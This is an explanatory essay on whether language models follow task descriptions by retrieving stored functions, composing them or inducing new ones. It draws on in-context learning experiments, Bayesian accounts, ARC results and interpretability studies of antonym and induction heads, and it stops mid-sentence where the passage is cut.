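# How a language model gets from a task description to behaviour: retrieval, induction or a mixture

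## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers pretrain it by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that govern its computation, until it predicts a huge body of text well. Even with the weights then fixed, the model's behaviour varies greatly with its input. If "hot" follows the instruction "Give the antonym of each word", a competent model continues with "cold", but if the instruction is "Translate each word into French", it continues with "chaud". The instruction determines which function from inputs to outputs the model carries out, and researchers still disagree about how.

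The disagreement goes back at least to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, in which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. They used "in-context learning" to mean adapting to a task from the prompt alone, with no change to the weights, and measured it in three settings. In the few-shot setting, the prompt contains demonstrations, which are input-output pairs such as "hot → cold", typically 10 to 100 of them. The one-shot setting allows a single demonstration. In the zero-shot setting, the model receives only a task description, words that say what to do. They wrote that in every setting the model uses abilities from pretraining "to rapidly adapt to or recognize the desired task".

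Recognising a task and adapting to it are different processes. A model that recognises a task uses the prompt to select a function it already had, while a model that adapts gains a function it lacked. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open which of these happens. In a footnote they kept their terms neutral between the two, and in their discussion of limitations they described a spectrum. It runs from training text that contains demonstrations just like those in the test, through the same task in a different format and then a particular style of a general task such as question answering, to learning a skill "entirely de novo". They thought GPT-3's place on the spectrum might vary by task. In their view, translation must be learned in pretraining, while unscrambling words and defining nonsense words "seem especially likely to be learned de novo".

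This was a guess based on how the tasks looked, and the nonsense words are weaker evidence than they seem. Given the definition 'To "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it', GPT-3 wrote a sentence in which people "screeghed at each other". The verb was new, but textbooks and dictionaries often define a word and then use it in a sentence, so the model may have recognised an old task and slotted a new word into it. Most of the later dispute is about this same question of whether a model has learned a new task or recognised an old one.

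### The function a description fixes

Write C for the part of the prompt that gives the task, and x for the input to which the task applies. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, write T(C, x) for the output of one transformer block, the repeating unit of these networks, with context C and query x. The same notation serves for a whole model. Hold C fixed, let x vary, and a function of x alone remains:

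f_C(x) = T(C, x)

This is the induced function. If C is "Give the antonym", then f_C(hot) = cold. (Strictly, the output is a set of probabilities over continuations, and "cold" is the most probable one.)

Every C, even a line of gibberish, yields an f_C. Dherin and colleagues derive, for a single block, a weight change that would exactly reproduce the effect of the context. They point out that the formula holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained model. So neither the existence of f_C nor its restatement as a weight change is evidence that the model has learned anything. The open question is how C, acting through the weights, determines which f_C results.

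We can separate three stages: reading the description, determining the function, and applying the function to an input. Suppose a model answers "warm" when asked for the antonym of "hot". It may have misread the description because the word "antonym" was rare in its training text. It may have read the description correctly but settled on the wrong function, such as "give a related word". Or it may have had the right function but applied it unreliably to this pair. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish these failures, and only a failure at the second stage is relevant to the question.

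In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish what a model learns from its context, how it learns it and how it applies it. They treat adapting to a description as a form of in-context learning in its own right, and observe that most theoretical and mechanistic work has studied only demonstrations. That imbalance affects nearly all the evidence on the question.

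A transformer does not necessarily keep the three stages separate. Fixing and applying could be a single computation, without the model ever representing "antonym" separately from "hot". Whether some internal state represents f_C is an empirical question. Researchers look for such a state when they search for function vectors, states that make a model perform a task when added to another run.

### Retrieval, composition and induction

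On the retrieval view, f_C is a function the model learned in training, or a weighted blend of several such functions, and the description only selects it. On the induction view, the model uses C to work out a function it did not learn in training. Composition lies between the two, where the model builds a new function from ones it already learned, such as f_C(x) = h(g(x)) when it learned g and h in training but not their composition.

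For "give the antonym" these views predict the same output, but their predictions differ for a task that was absent from training. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) define absence by modelling training as a draw from a finite set of tasks, where each task t has a prior probability π(t). A task is in the support if π(t) is above zero, and absent otherwise. Similarly, an instruction i is supported for task t if p(i | t) is above zero, which means that training sometimes paired this wording with this task. Their example is the Indian English "please revert with the numbers", where "revert" means "reply". The word is common in text about code, where it means "undo", but training may never have paired it with the task of drafting a reply. Testing a model with an unfamiliar instruction for a familiar task is therefore different from testing it on an unfamiliar task.

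Retrieval, taken strictly, cannot reach a task outside the support. If the model weighs tasks by Bayes' rule, the weight of a task given the context is proportional to its prior times the probability of the context under that task:

p(t | C) ∝ π(t) · p(C | t)

A prior of zero stays zero however clear the prompt is.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small six-layer transformers on a dice game. Each task is a loaded die, and the model predicts the next roll from the rolls so far. Suppose training contained two dice, one that shows a six with probability 0.5 and one that shows it with probability 0.1, with the other faces equally likely. A new die shows a six with probability 0.3. A model that retrieves computes how probable each old die is, given the rolls, and averages their predictions, weighted by those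 probabilities. Its prediction for a six may pass through 0.3 early on. As rolls accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the old die that fits better, here the 0.5 die, and the prediction settles near 0.5, which is wrong. A model that tallies the faces ends near 0.3, and it would approach the true probabilities for any other die too. Yan and colleagues call the first mode Bayesian task retrieval and the second extrapolative task learning.

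Composition predicts a patchier pattern. The model should succeed at a new task when it has practised the parts and fail when a part is missing, however well the description explains the task. Tong and colleagues show that a model cannot directly select a task with zero prior, but can still perform it through a plan whose steps are all supported. Errors accumulate across the steps, so one weak step can make the whole task fail. However, Tong and colleagues take the plan as given, and much of what needs explaining about task descriptions is how the model gets from the words to the plan. Induction predicts that success depends mainly on whether the prompt contains enough to determine the function, and much less on what training included. A composed function is new as a whole but made of old parts, so it could be counted as either retrieval or induction. It needs a separate name because it fails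 in a different way from both.

An extreme case shows how little the weights might contribute in principle. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) take a single attention layer with random, untrained weights and prove that for any reasonably smooth function, there is a prompt that makes the layer approximate it at every input. Since the layer is untrained, it does this without using any function learned in training. The proof uses the weighted averages that attention already computes. Hsu and Lai sample the function at a number of points, then solve linear equations for prompt vectors that make the layer weight each sampled value by how close its point is to the input. Sampling more points gives a better approximation.

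But these are "soft" prompts, made of arbitrary numbers instead of words, and building one requires access to the weights and the function's values. Such a prompt is almost a table of the function. "Give the antonym", by contrast, contains no antonyms, so they have to come from the weights.

Some of the disagreement is about words. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* quotes Sewon Min, who has studied what demonstrations contribute, as reserving "learning" for the acquisition of a new intrinsic ability, which on her view requires changes to the weights. If so, nothing that happens after training is learning, and the definition alone settles the question. Defining induction by functions and support keeps the question open, but requires someone to say which functions a model acquired. With loaded dice, the experimenter has a list of them. No such list exists for a model pretrained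 on much of the internet, and even the idea of a finite set of tasks is a simplification that theorists adopt for convenience.

Developers also enlarge the support deliberately through instruction tuning, which is further training after pretraining on many tasks, each given as a written instruction with a suitable response. Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023), in *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, report that GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, did poorly without such tuning on instructions written for human crowd workers, whereas tuned models such as T5, OPT and Llama followed complex instructions for unseen tasks remarkably well. But according to Lampinen and colleagues, models already respond to descriptions to some degree after pretraining alone, and in some cases a description works nearly as well as demonstrations. An improvement after tuning is consistent with both retrieval and induction,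 because tuning adds pairings of wording and task for the model to retrieve and may also give it practice at turning unfamiliar wordings into behaviour.

### What "induced" does and does not mean

In "induced function", "induced" means "brought about" without specifying how, so a retrieved function is also an induced function. Hsu and Lai use the word more narrowly when they contrast behaviour stored in the weights with behaviour "induced at inference time". Reading "induced function" in their sense would rule out retrieval by definition and so assume an answer to the question.

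Classical induction runs from cases to a rule, and much of the field uses the term that way. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) gives as an example the "instruction induction" of Honovich and colleagues, who show a model input-output pairs and ask it to write the instruction behind them. Following a description goes in the opposite direction. The rule is on the page and the cases are still to come. What the model may have to work out is a computation that carries the rule out, and calling that "induction" stretches the word. (Induction heads are different again. They are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, so that "Harry" yields "Potter" once "Harry Potter" has appeared.)

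*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defines two related terms in work on demonstrations. Task recognition is identifying the task from the inputs and the set of labels, ignoring which label goes with which input. Task learning is picking up that pairing. The paper isolates recognition by assigning the labels in the demonstrations at random, and isolates learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that only the pairing carries information.

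A bare description has no pairs to scramble, so these tests cannot be applied to it directly. The nearest substitute is to describe a task that was not in the training data. Pan and colleagues also concede that a model might learn a mapping by matching patterns in the prompt to concepts from pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition.

### Three running examples

The antonym task is "Give the antonym of each word". Both the task and its wording are almost certainly in the support of any large model, so retrieval is the obvious first guess.

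The backwards task is "Give the antonym of each word, spelled backwards", so that "hot" yields "dloc". A model that can only select a stored function should do just one of the two steps, answering "cold" or "toh". A model that composes the two should answer "dloc" about as often as its skill at each allows. Reversal is hard because models take in words as chunks rather than letters, so a failure may belong to the applying stage. It also matters whether the model answers directly, because if it first writes "cold" and then reverses it, the intermediate result is already in the text.

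It is hard to be sure that such a task is absent from training. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for overlaps with their word-reversal test and found that most of the hits were palindromes or trivial unscramblings, such as "kayak = kayak". This is decent evidence that the model had not memorised the test's answers, but weaker evidence that the training text contained no explanation of how to reverse a word.

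The wug task states a rule in invented words: "A noun takes the ending -or if the thing is big and -nak if there are many. Write 'wug' for many big things." The answer is "wug-or-nak". The model for it is an experiment in *From Copying to Composition* (2026), where each prompt assigns new endings to four feature values (big and many among them), shows three of the four combinations, and asks for the remaining one on a new stem. In symbols, the target is

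f_φ(s, u, v) = s ∥ φ(u) ∥ φ(v)

where s is the stem, u and v are the feature values, φ is the prompt's own assignment of endings, and ∥ joins strings. The experimenters draw the words, endings and assignments afresh for every prompt. A model that merely copies the closest solved case, "big one zud = zud-or-um", writes "wug-or-um", and the score counts that as wrong. The running example drops the solved cases and keeps only the stated rule.

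No stored function attaches -nak to plurals, so the wug task looks like the strongest case for the induction view. A defender of retrieval can reply, as with "screeg", that training gave the model a more general function, "look up the ending in the definitions and attach it", which takes the invented endings as data. On that account, f_C is new but comes from a procedure the model already had. Perhaps the hardest question in the dispute is whether this reply defends retrieval or makes the word "retrieval" too broad to mean anything.

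### Looking inside the model

Behaviour alone often fits more than one view, so much of the evidence comes from the internals of transformers. At each position in the text, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. McCormick (2025) compares it to an assembly line, where each component reads from the stream and adds something to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, while feed-forward layers, or MLPs, work on each position separately. A description at the start of a prompt can therefore affect what happens at "hot" only through attention.

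An attention head picks out the positions that matter and transforms what it finds there. The post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* identifies, in models of various sizes and architectures, heads whose transformation takes "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south". So much of the antonym function is already in the weights before anyone types an instruction, as the retrieval view requires. Whether the instruction works by activating those heads is a separate question.

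Answering questions of that sort requires intervention, and the standard tool is activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) sets out the procedure. For the antonym task, an experimenter would run the model on "Give the antonym: hot" and save its internal states, then run it on "Give the synonym: hot" while overwriting the state at one chosen place with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "cold", the saved state was sufficient to bring about the antonym behaviour in that setting. Patching in the other direction, from the synonym run into the antonym run, tests whether the state was necessary. The two tests can give different results, for example when a backup component takes over from the disrupted one. Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts,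 so it misses whatever they share, such as the demand for a single English word.

The AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same internal features (patterns of activity that researchers can interpret) for smallness and oppositeness triggered a feature for largeness. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that when the researchers replaced the values for "antonym" in Claude 3.5 Haiku with values for "synonym", the model answered "little" instead of "large". In that model, the operation is therefore separable from the word it operates on, and determining which function to apply is to that extent distinct from applying it.

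The swap doesn't show where the function came from, because an internal state that carries "antonym" could point to a stored mapping or be the result of working one out. For antonyms, the heads just described make the first reading more natural. That reading can't apply to "wug-or-nak", because the model has no stored mapping from "many" to -nak.

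## The retrieval view: a prompt selects a function the model already has

Three pairs of French and English sentences are far too few to teach anyone French. If a model translates a fourth sentence correctly after seeing them, it must have learned the vocabulary and grammar in training, and the pairs can have done little more than show it which ability to use. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) used this argument against the idea that GPT-3 learns tasks from demonstrations. In their view, a prompt mostly performs "task location", which means picking out a task the model has already learned.

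If so, a well-chosen prompt without demonstrations should do about as well. They tried this on French-to-English translation with Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller GPT-3 models, and scored the output by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. One prompt format copied OpenAI's. Another contained only "French:", the sentence and "English:". A third announced that a masterful French translator would now translate the phrase flawlessly. Curie's scores were:

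| Prompt format | No demonstrations | One | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French: … English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 32.9 | not reported | not reported |

The labels alone scored higher than OpenAI's format with ten demonstrations. Adding ten demonstrations to the labels raised the score by 0.1 points, but adding one lowered it by almost six, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story.

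The other numbers are less favourable. On Babbage, only the translator prompt beat ten demonstrations in OpenAI's format (26.5 against 25.1). For the model that Reynolds and McDonell matched to Curie, OpenAI reported a score of 38.3 with 64 demonstrations, higher than any in the table. Reynolds and McDonell also had the budget to test only one task, translation, and even Brown and colleagues had attributed translation performance to pretraining.

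The argument fits descriptions even better than demonstrations, because a few words can produce so much behaviour that nearly all of it must come from the weights. Reynolds and McDonell use "signifier" for any pattern that picks out a task. Their example is "translate French to English", which stands for a mapping over every possible French phrase without explaining how to translate one. A signifier doesn't have to name the task. Asking how Gandhi would answer a moral question brings in a set of views that would take paragraphs to write out.

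### Chollet's program database

François Chollet, an AI researcher, developed this view further in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023). He starts from word2vec, a 2013 system that represented words as points in a space and placed words that often occur together near each other. One fixed step in that space led from many male nouns to their female equivalents, so king − man + woman landed near queen, although nobody had trained the system to do such arithmetic. Chollet thinks large language models have learned millions of far more complex functions, which he calls vector programs, in the same incidental way.

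On this picture the model resembles a database of programs, and a prompt is a query. Take "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", followed by a poem. The words "rewrite this in the style of" are the key that finds the program, while "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. In the notation of f_C, the stored program has two places, g(style, text), and the description fills one of them:

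f_C(x) = g(Shakespeare, x)

So the model doesn't need a separate Shakespeare program, and the induced function can be new even though the program already existed. The retrieval view explains the wug task in the same way.

The programs in Chollet's database also vary continuously, so "lyrically rephrase this text in the style of x" retrieves a slightly different program than "rewrite" does. He offers this as a mental model to use alongside others. It is too loose to predict much, and a probabilistic version is more exact.

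### A probability for each task

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start from the structure of documents. A short biography, for example, tends to run from name to nationality to occupation. To predict its next word well, a model has to infer the hidden kind of document, which they call a concept. The same inference works on prompts. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model that has inferred the biography concept completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

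With tasks in place of concepts, the weights p(t | C), known as posteriors, follow from Bayes' rule as they did for the loaded dice, and the model averages the tasks' predictions using them:

p(y | C, x) = Σ_t p(y | x, t) p(t | C)

Strictly, the input x is also evidence about the task. Suppose a model can give a word's synonym, give its antonym or spell it backwards, and the instruction is "Write the opposite". People would often use those words to ask for an antonym, might occasionally use them to ask for the word spelled backwards, and would seldom use them to ask for a synonym.

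| Task | Prior | Probability of the wording | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| Antonym | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Reversal | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.07 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.071, gives each task's posterior probability. The antonym task has the highest, although the synonym task was twice as common in training. If the antonym task gives "cold" a probability of 0.9 after "hot", the synonym task 0.02 and reversal 0, then the average weighted by the posterior is about 0.76. Some probability remains on "warm", from the synonym task, and "toh", from reversal.

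Xie and colleagues proved that, as demonstrations accumulate, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero, provided that each demonstration carries enough information to outweigh the noise from stringing unrelated examples together. If each demonstration were twice as probable under the right concept as under its rival, ten of them would favour the right one by 1,024 to 1. A task description has to single out the task without this repeated evidence, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

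They also trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, but it did not improve when the training text came from a single concept. In-context learning also failed on concepts outside the original five, as expected if the model can only weigh tasks it knows. The theory fits less well with the finding that an LSTM, an older kind of network, answered 95.8% of prompts correctly and a 12-layer transformer 81.2%, even though the two predicted held-out text about equally well. Two models that had learned the training distribution perfectly would draw the same inferences, so the formula describes an ideal that real networks approach to different degrees.

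*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models. But a good fit to Bayes' rule isn't by itself evidence of retrieval. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes transformers that behaved like Bayesian predictors even on classes of function absent from pretraining.

### Prompts with the wrong content

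If a prompt only has to identify the task, a model shouldn't need everything the prompt contains. Sewon Min and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). They replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with labels drawn at random from the same set, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. The models evidently weren't learning from the demonstrations which label went with which input. The altered prompts still showed the kind of input, the possible labels and the format, which was enough for the models to recognise a familiar task.

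Random labels are fairly mild misinformation, though, because with two labels half of them are right by chance. Pan and colleagues later found that task recognition hardly improved with model size, whereas task learning improved with model size and the number of demonstrations. The 2022 result therefore gives little evidence of what larger models can learn from correct labels.

Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick (2022) ran a similar experiment with instructions. They wrote more than 30 prompts for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, some apt and others irrelevant or misleading. When they trained models on a small number of labelled examples, the models learned about as fast with many of the bad prompts as with the good ones. But the models could have identified the task from the labelled examples whatever the instruction said, so the result fits an induction view as well as a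 retrieval view.

Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, tested more systematically which parts of an instruction matter. They trained models of 400 million to 3 billion weights on several hundred tasks, each with a written definition and two demonstrations, and tested them on held-out tasks. Then they retrained the models with incomplete or garbled definitions. On a measure of overlap with the reference answers, the largest model, T5-XL, scored 53.6 with full definitions and 44.3 with none. Definitions with their words in random order raised the score to 48.6, a little under half of the gain from full definitions. A bare list of the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and possible answers raised it to 53.2, almost as high as the full text did.

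A definition that still works when scrambled or cut down to a few tags looks much more like a search key than a set of directions. But in the same experiments, the models did take new material from the definition. Removing the list of possible answers from a classification task's definition made no difference when those answers had appeared in training, but lowered scores by 15.9 points when they were new. A defender of the retrieval view would count the labels as inputs to a stored program, as in the wug reply. All of these models were also tiny by current standards, and even among them, the largest lost about two points without the secondary details, which the smaller ones did not need.

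### What sensitivity to wording shows

Chollet also argues from the opposite observation, that small changes in wording affect how well a model does a task. "Rewrite" and "rephrase" convey the same information about the task, so a model that understood the request should do equally well with either. In practice, people have to try several wordings to find the best one, and Chollet concludes that the words serve as an address for a function the model already has.

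The Bayesian version of retrieval predicts both that bad wordings can work and that good ones can differ. In the three-task example, the vaguer instruction "Give the other word" might have a probability of 0.05 under both the synonym and antonym tasks and 0.01 under reversal. The posteriors would then be about 0.65, 0.33 and 0.02, respectively. Because the instruction is equally likely under the synonym and antonym tasks, the prior decides between them, and the model answers "warm". If the prompt also contained a dozen clear demonstrations of antonyms, the vague wording would hardly matter.

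But a model that could work out new functions would also be sensitive to wording if it sometimes misread the description. Another of Chollet's examples, adding "think step by step", keeps the task the same but changes how much intermediate work the model writes out. A better test would compare equally clear wordings that were paired with the task more or less often in training. The retrieval view predicts that the model would do worse with wordings rarely paired with the task, such as "revert" for "reply". Even that test would only show how a model finds a function it already has, not whether it can build one it lacks, so wording sensitivity seems to be weak evidence on the main question.

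### Following instructions without training on them

Instruction tuning offers a cleaner test of where the link between descriptions and behaviour comes from. If tuning creates that link, it should work only when the training data contains instructions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) took 1,030 instructions with good responses, deleted the instructions, and trained two models with 7 billion weights each on the responses alone. A language model then judged each one's answers against those of the same model tuned on the full pairs, where a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of these comparisons, up from 2.4% before any tuning, and OLMo-7B won 43.7%, up from 4.7%.

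Nothing in that training showed which response belonged to which instruction. Some responses begin by restating the question, but when Hewitt and colleagues removed the restatements, OLMo's win rate hardly changed. They also found that, given an instruction, untuned Llama assigned the matching response a higher probability than a response to a different instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. They suggest that untuned models fail to follow instructions because they assign an even higher probability to text that isn't a response, such as a further request.

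Training on a single narrow task worked too, though less well. Llama won 22.9% of comparisons after training only to write poems from titles, and 23.7% after training only on school maths problems. The maths-trained model answered in ordinary prose when asked how US states got their names, though many of its answers still ended with four hash signs and a number, the format of the maths data. After training on chess game records, however, Llama mostly produced chess moves whatever the request, and won 2.1% of comparisons.

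Hewitt and colleagues even got untuned Llama to follow instructions by multiplying its probabilities for each next token by those of three hand-written rules. One rule made stopping more likely as the response grew, another penalised repetition, and the third shifted the probabilities of 15 tokens, including "I" and "should". The combination won 24.4% of comparisons. It also gave a decent explanation of kickball. The rules contain nothing about kickball, so both the knowledge and the ability to connect it to the request came from pretraining.

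This is strong evidence that tuning mostly brings out something the model already has, but weaker evidence that the model has a stock of separate functions. Pretraining might instead have produced a general procedure for carrying out descriptions, one that would work on new tasks. The test requests were mostly everyday ones, so the results fit either possibility. The pretraining text may also have contained instruction data. Developers had begun to mix it in by 2024, and Hewitt and colleagues couldn't rule this out for Llama. OLMo's developers hadn't intentionally included any, and its results were similar. Mixing in instruction data makes the experiment hard to repeat cleanly on newer models.

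### Where interpolation stops being retrieval

An ordinary database returns only what someone put into it. Chollet says a language model can return "a lot more", because a prompt can point to a place between stored programs. Whether that still counts as retrieval depends on what "between" means.

Suppose a model was trained to add 2 and to add 4, and a prompt makes the two tasks equally likely. If the model averages the two tasks' predictions, as the Bayesian formula does, then for the input 10 it answers 12 or 14 with equal probability, and never 13. But the model might instead average the functions themselves. If each function is a step in some internal space, like word2vec's step from male to female nouns, then a step of intermediate length could add 3, and the model would answer 13, which is wrong for both trained tasks.

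Averaged predictions are still retrieval, since every answer comes from a function the model acquired in training. Adding 3 is outside the support, so a model that does it has gone beyond strict retrieval, though it may not have worked anything out from the description. Such a model should succeed between trained functions and close to them, but get worse farther away, so it should fail at "add 900". Chollet himself expects some of what lies between the stored points to be inaccurate or meaningless. Someone who defends the database view can therefore accept new functions and still make a claim that experiments could refute. No experiment could refute it, however, if every success were explained afterwards as interpolation. This is a real danger because the space has thousands of dimensions and nobody has measured how far apart the tasks are.

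The word "retrieval" can also cover too much if stored programs take inputs. "Rewrite in the style of" takes one input from the description, and "attach the endings defined above" takes several. In the extreme case, the stored program is "do what the description says", which takes the whole description as its input, and every success counts as retrieval. It seems reasonable to stop using the word when the description supplies the steps of the computation as well as the values they operate on. "Shakespeare" and "-nak" are values, whereas "swap the first and third letters, then double the word if it starts with a vowel" gives steps. Saying that the model retrieved a program for following steps leaves most of its behaviour unexplained.

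### Chollet on reasoning models

Chollet has since narrowed his claim. In 2019 he published ARC, a collection of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask for the output that matches a new grid. Each puzzle follows a different rule so that nobody can prepare for it. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he described ordinary language models as limited to "memorize, fetch, apply". Their ARC scores supported this description, with zero for GPT-3 and 5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation.

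He concluded that o3 could recombine stored functions into a new program for the task in hand, an ability that earlier models had lacked. His guess was that it searched through possible chains of written reasoning, each of which acts as a program in plain language. The database survives in this account, as the supply of parts. (OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and nobody outside the company had tested one without that preparation, so some of the jump may have come from familiarity.)

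In January 2026, in *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues credited reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence" but still held that the models' performance depended on how well pretraining covered the domain. They reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as bare arrays of integers, called the number 3 green. ARC uses that colour for 3, but the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

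The latest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into small unfamiliar games where it must discover the rules and the goal by acting. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model, at its highest effort setting, scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% when the set-up preserved its reasoning between requests. The model wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for planning. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence.

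These games come without a task description, so they are only indirect evidence on the question. But a model that discovers a game's rules, writes them down and plays by them is following a description it has just written, which it can't have retrieved whole from training. The individual steps, each taken in a single pass through the network, may well be retrievals, and Chollet's original picture is most plausible for them.

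## The induction view: the model works out a new function from the prompt

On the induction view, training gives a model a general procedure for inferring functions, and the prompt is the data it works on. As a simple example, a spreadsheet's line-fitting tool stores only a method for finding a line, which it uses to work out the line for each new set of points. Min would not call this learning in a language model, since no weights change. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2026) argues that mathematically it does count, although the models also rely on prior knowledge.

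Nearly all the evidence for this view comes from demonstrations, not descriptions. Input-output pairs are clearly data, and experimenters can generate them from functions that nobody has named. A task description contains no such pairs, so the results apply to descriptions only by analogy.

### Fitting functions that were not in training

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, wanted to know whether models learn new tasks from examples or are "simply indexing into a vast set of known tasks". Since nobody can list the tasks in ordinary text, they trained a small transformer, with 9.5 million weights, on nothing but numbers. For each training prompt they drew a random linear function of 20 inputs,

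f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

then listed some inputs with their outputs and trained the model to predict the next output.

Suppose a version with two inputs has coefficients 3 and −2. The demonstrations (1, 0) → 3 and (0, 1) → −2 determine both coefficients, so the answer for (2, 5) is 6 − 10 = −4. After the first demonstration alone, the best guess is to treat the unknown coefficient as zero and answer 6. With 20 inputs, the model's predictions closely matched those of least squares, the standard method for fitting linear functions, both before and after there were enough demonstrations to determine the coefficients. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the model's error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40.

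The model can't have done this by finding the closest function from its training. It was trained on 32 million sets of coefficients, and Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among them would give an error of about 0.2. When they trained another model on only 10,000 sets, the best match would have given an error of about 0.5, but that model still did almost as well on new functions as the first.

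The run with 10,000 sets is harder to explain as retrieval. When the experimenters draw new coefficients for every prompt, any linear function could come up, so one could argue that training covered all of them. A fixed list of 10,000 leaves out almost every linear function. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the best strategy for the training objective in such a set-up is always to pick one of the training tasks. A model that fits a new function well has therefore departed from that strategy, though whether this happens depends on the number of training tasks.

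The model learned a narrower procedure than least squares. When Garg and colleagues tripled the size of the inputs, its error after 40 demonstrations rose to 0.58, whereas least squares would still have been exact. Training on other families of functions produced procedures suited to those families. After 100 examples from an unseen decision tree, one model had an error of 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program. That comparison favours the transformer, which was trained on exactly this kind of tree, while XGBoost is designed to work with any data.

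So a transformer trained only to infer functions can learn a procedure for doing so. Garg and colleagues left open whether large language models have such a procedure. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*. They drew random curves from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions whose smoothness can be chosen, and gave the models up to 49 noisy points from each curve as text. With more points, the models' errors generally approached those of a statistical method that was given the Gaussian process used to generate the curves.

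The errors were also well below those of a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the output of the closest earlier input. This is weak evidence that the models were not just recalling earlier points, though Akata and colleagues take it as a sign of that. They set the noise as high as the variation in the functions, and at that level answering zero every time would do at least as well as the nearest-neighbour rule. The fact that the errors approached the statistical optimum is better evidence. It suggests that models trained mainly on text can do something like regression on curves they have never seen, but it does not show how they do it.

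### From copying tokens to copying functions

The mechanism is clearer for induction heads, the copying components that complete "Harry" with "Potter". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how each one works with a previous-token head, an attention head in an earlier layer that adds to the state at "Potter" the information that "Harry" came just before. When "Harry" appears again, the induction head finds the position with that information, reads "Potter" there and makes it more likely as the next token. The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred together in training, so the circuit carries out a small procedure rather than looking up memorised pairs.

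Olsson and colleagues proposed that such heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. Their evidence was causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that disabling all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on invented token sequences, while disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion weights did far worse without its induction heads but still beat chance.

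An induction head of this kind can only repeat a token that has already appeared. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a task that can't be solved this way. After "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", a model might complete "3+3=" with 6, by ordinary arithmetic, or with 7, by adding one as the examples do. They tested six models with 7 to 14 billion weights and made sure that the right answer never appeared among the earlier answers. All six learned to add one to some degree, and all improved with more demonstrations. Llama 3 (8 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion) were almost perfect after eight. A single demonstration can be enough. In the paper's slides (Ye, Ren and Jia, 2026), Llama 3 answers 5 to "2+2=" after seeing only "1+1=3".

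To trace the extra step, Ye and colleagues ran Gemma-2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, on the odd sums and on matching ordinary ones. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that follows one route through the network at a time. They copied a head's output from the ordinary run into the odd run and let the change travel only along the chosen route. If the answer moved from 7 back towards 6, the head had helped to add one along that route. They found three groups of heads, which they think work in this order:

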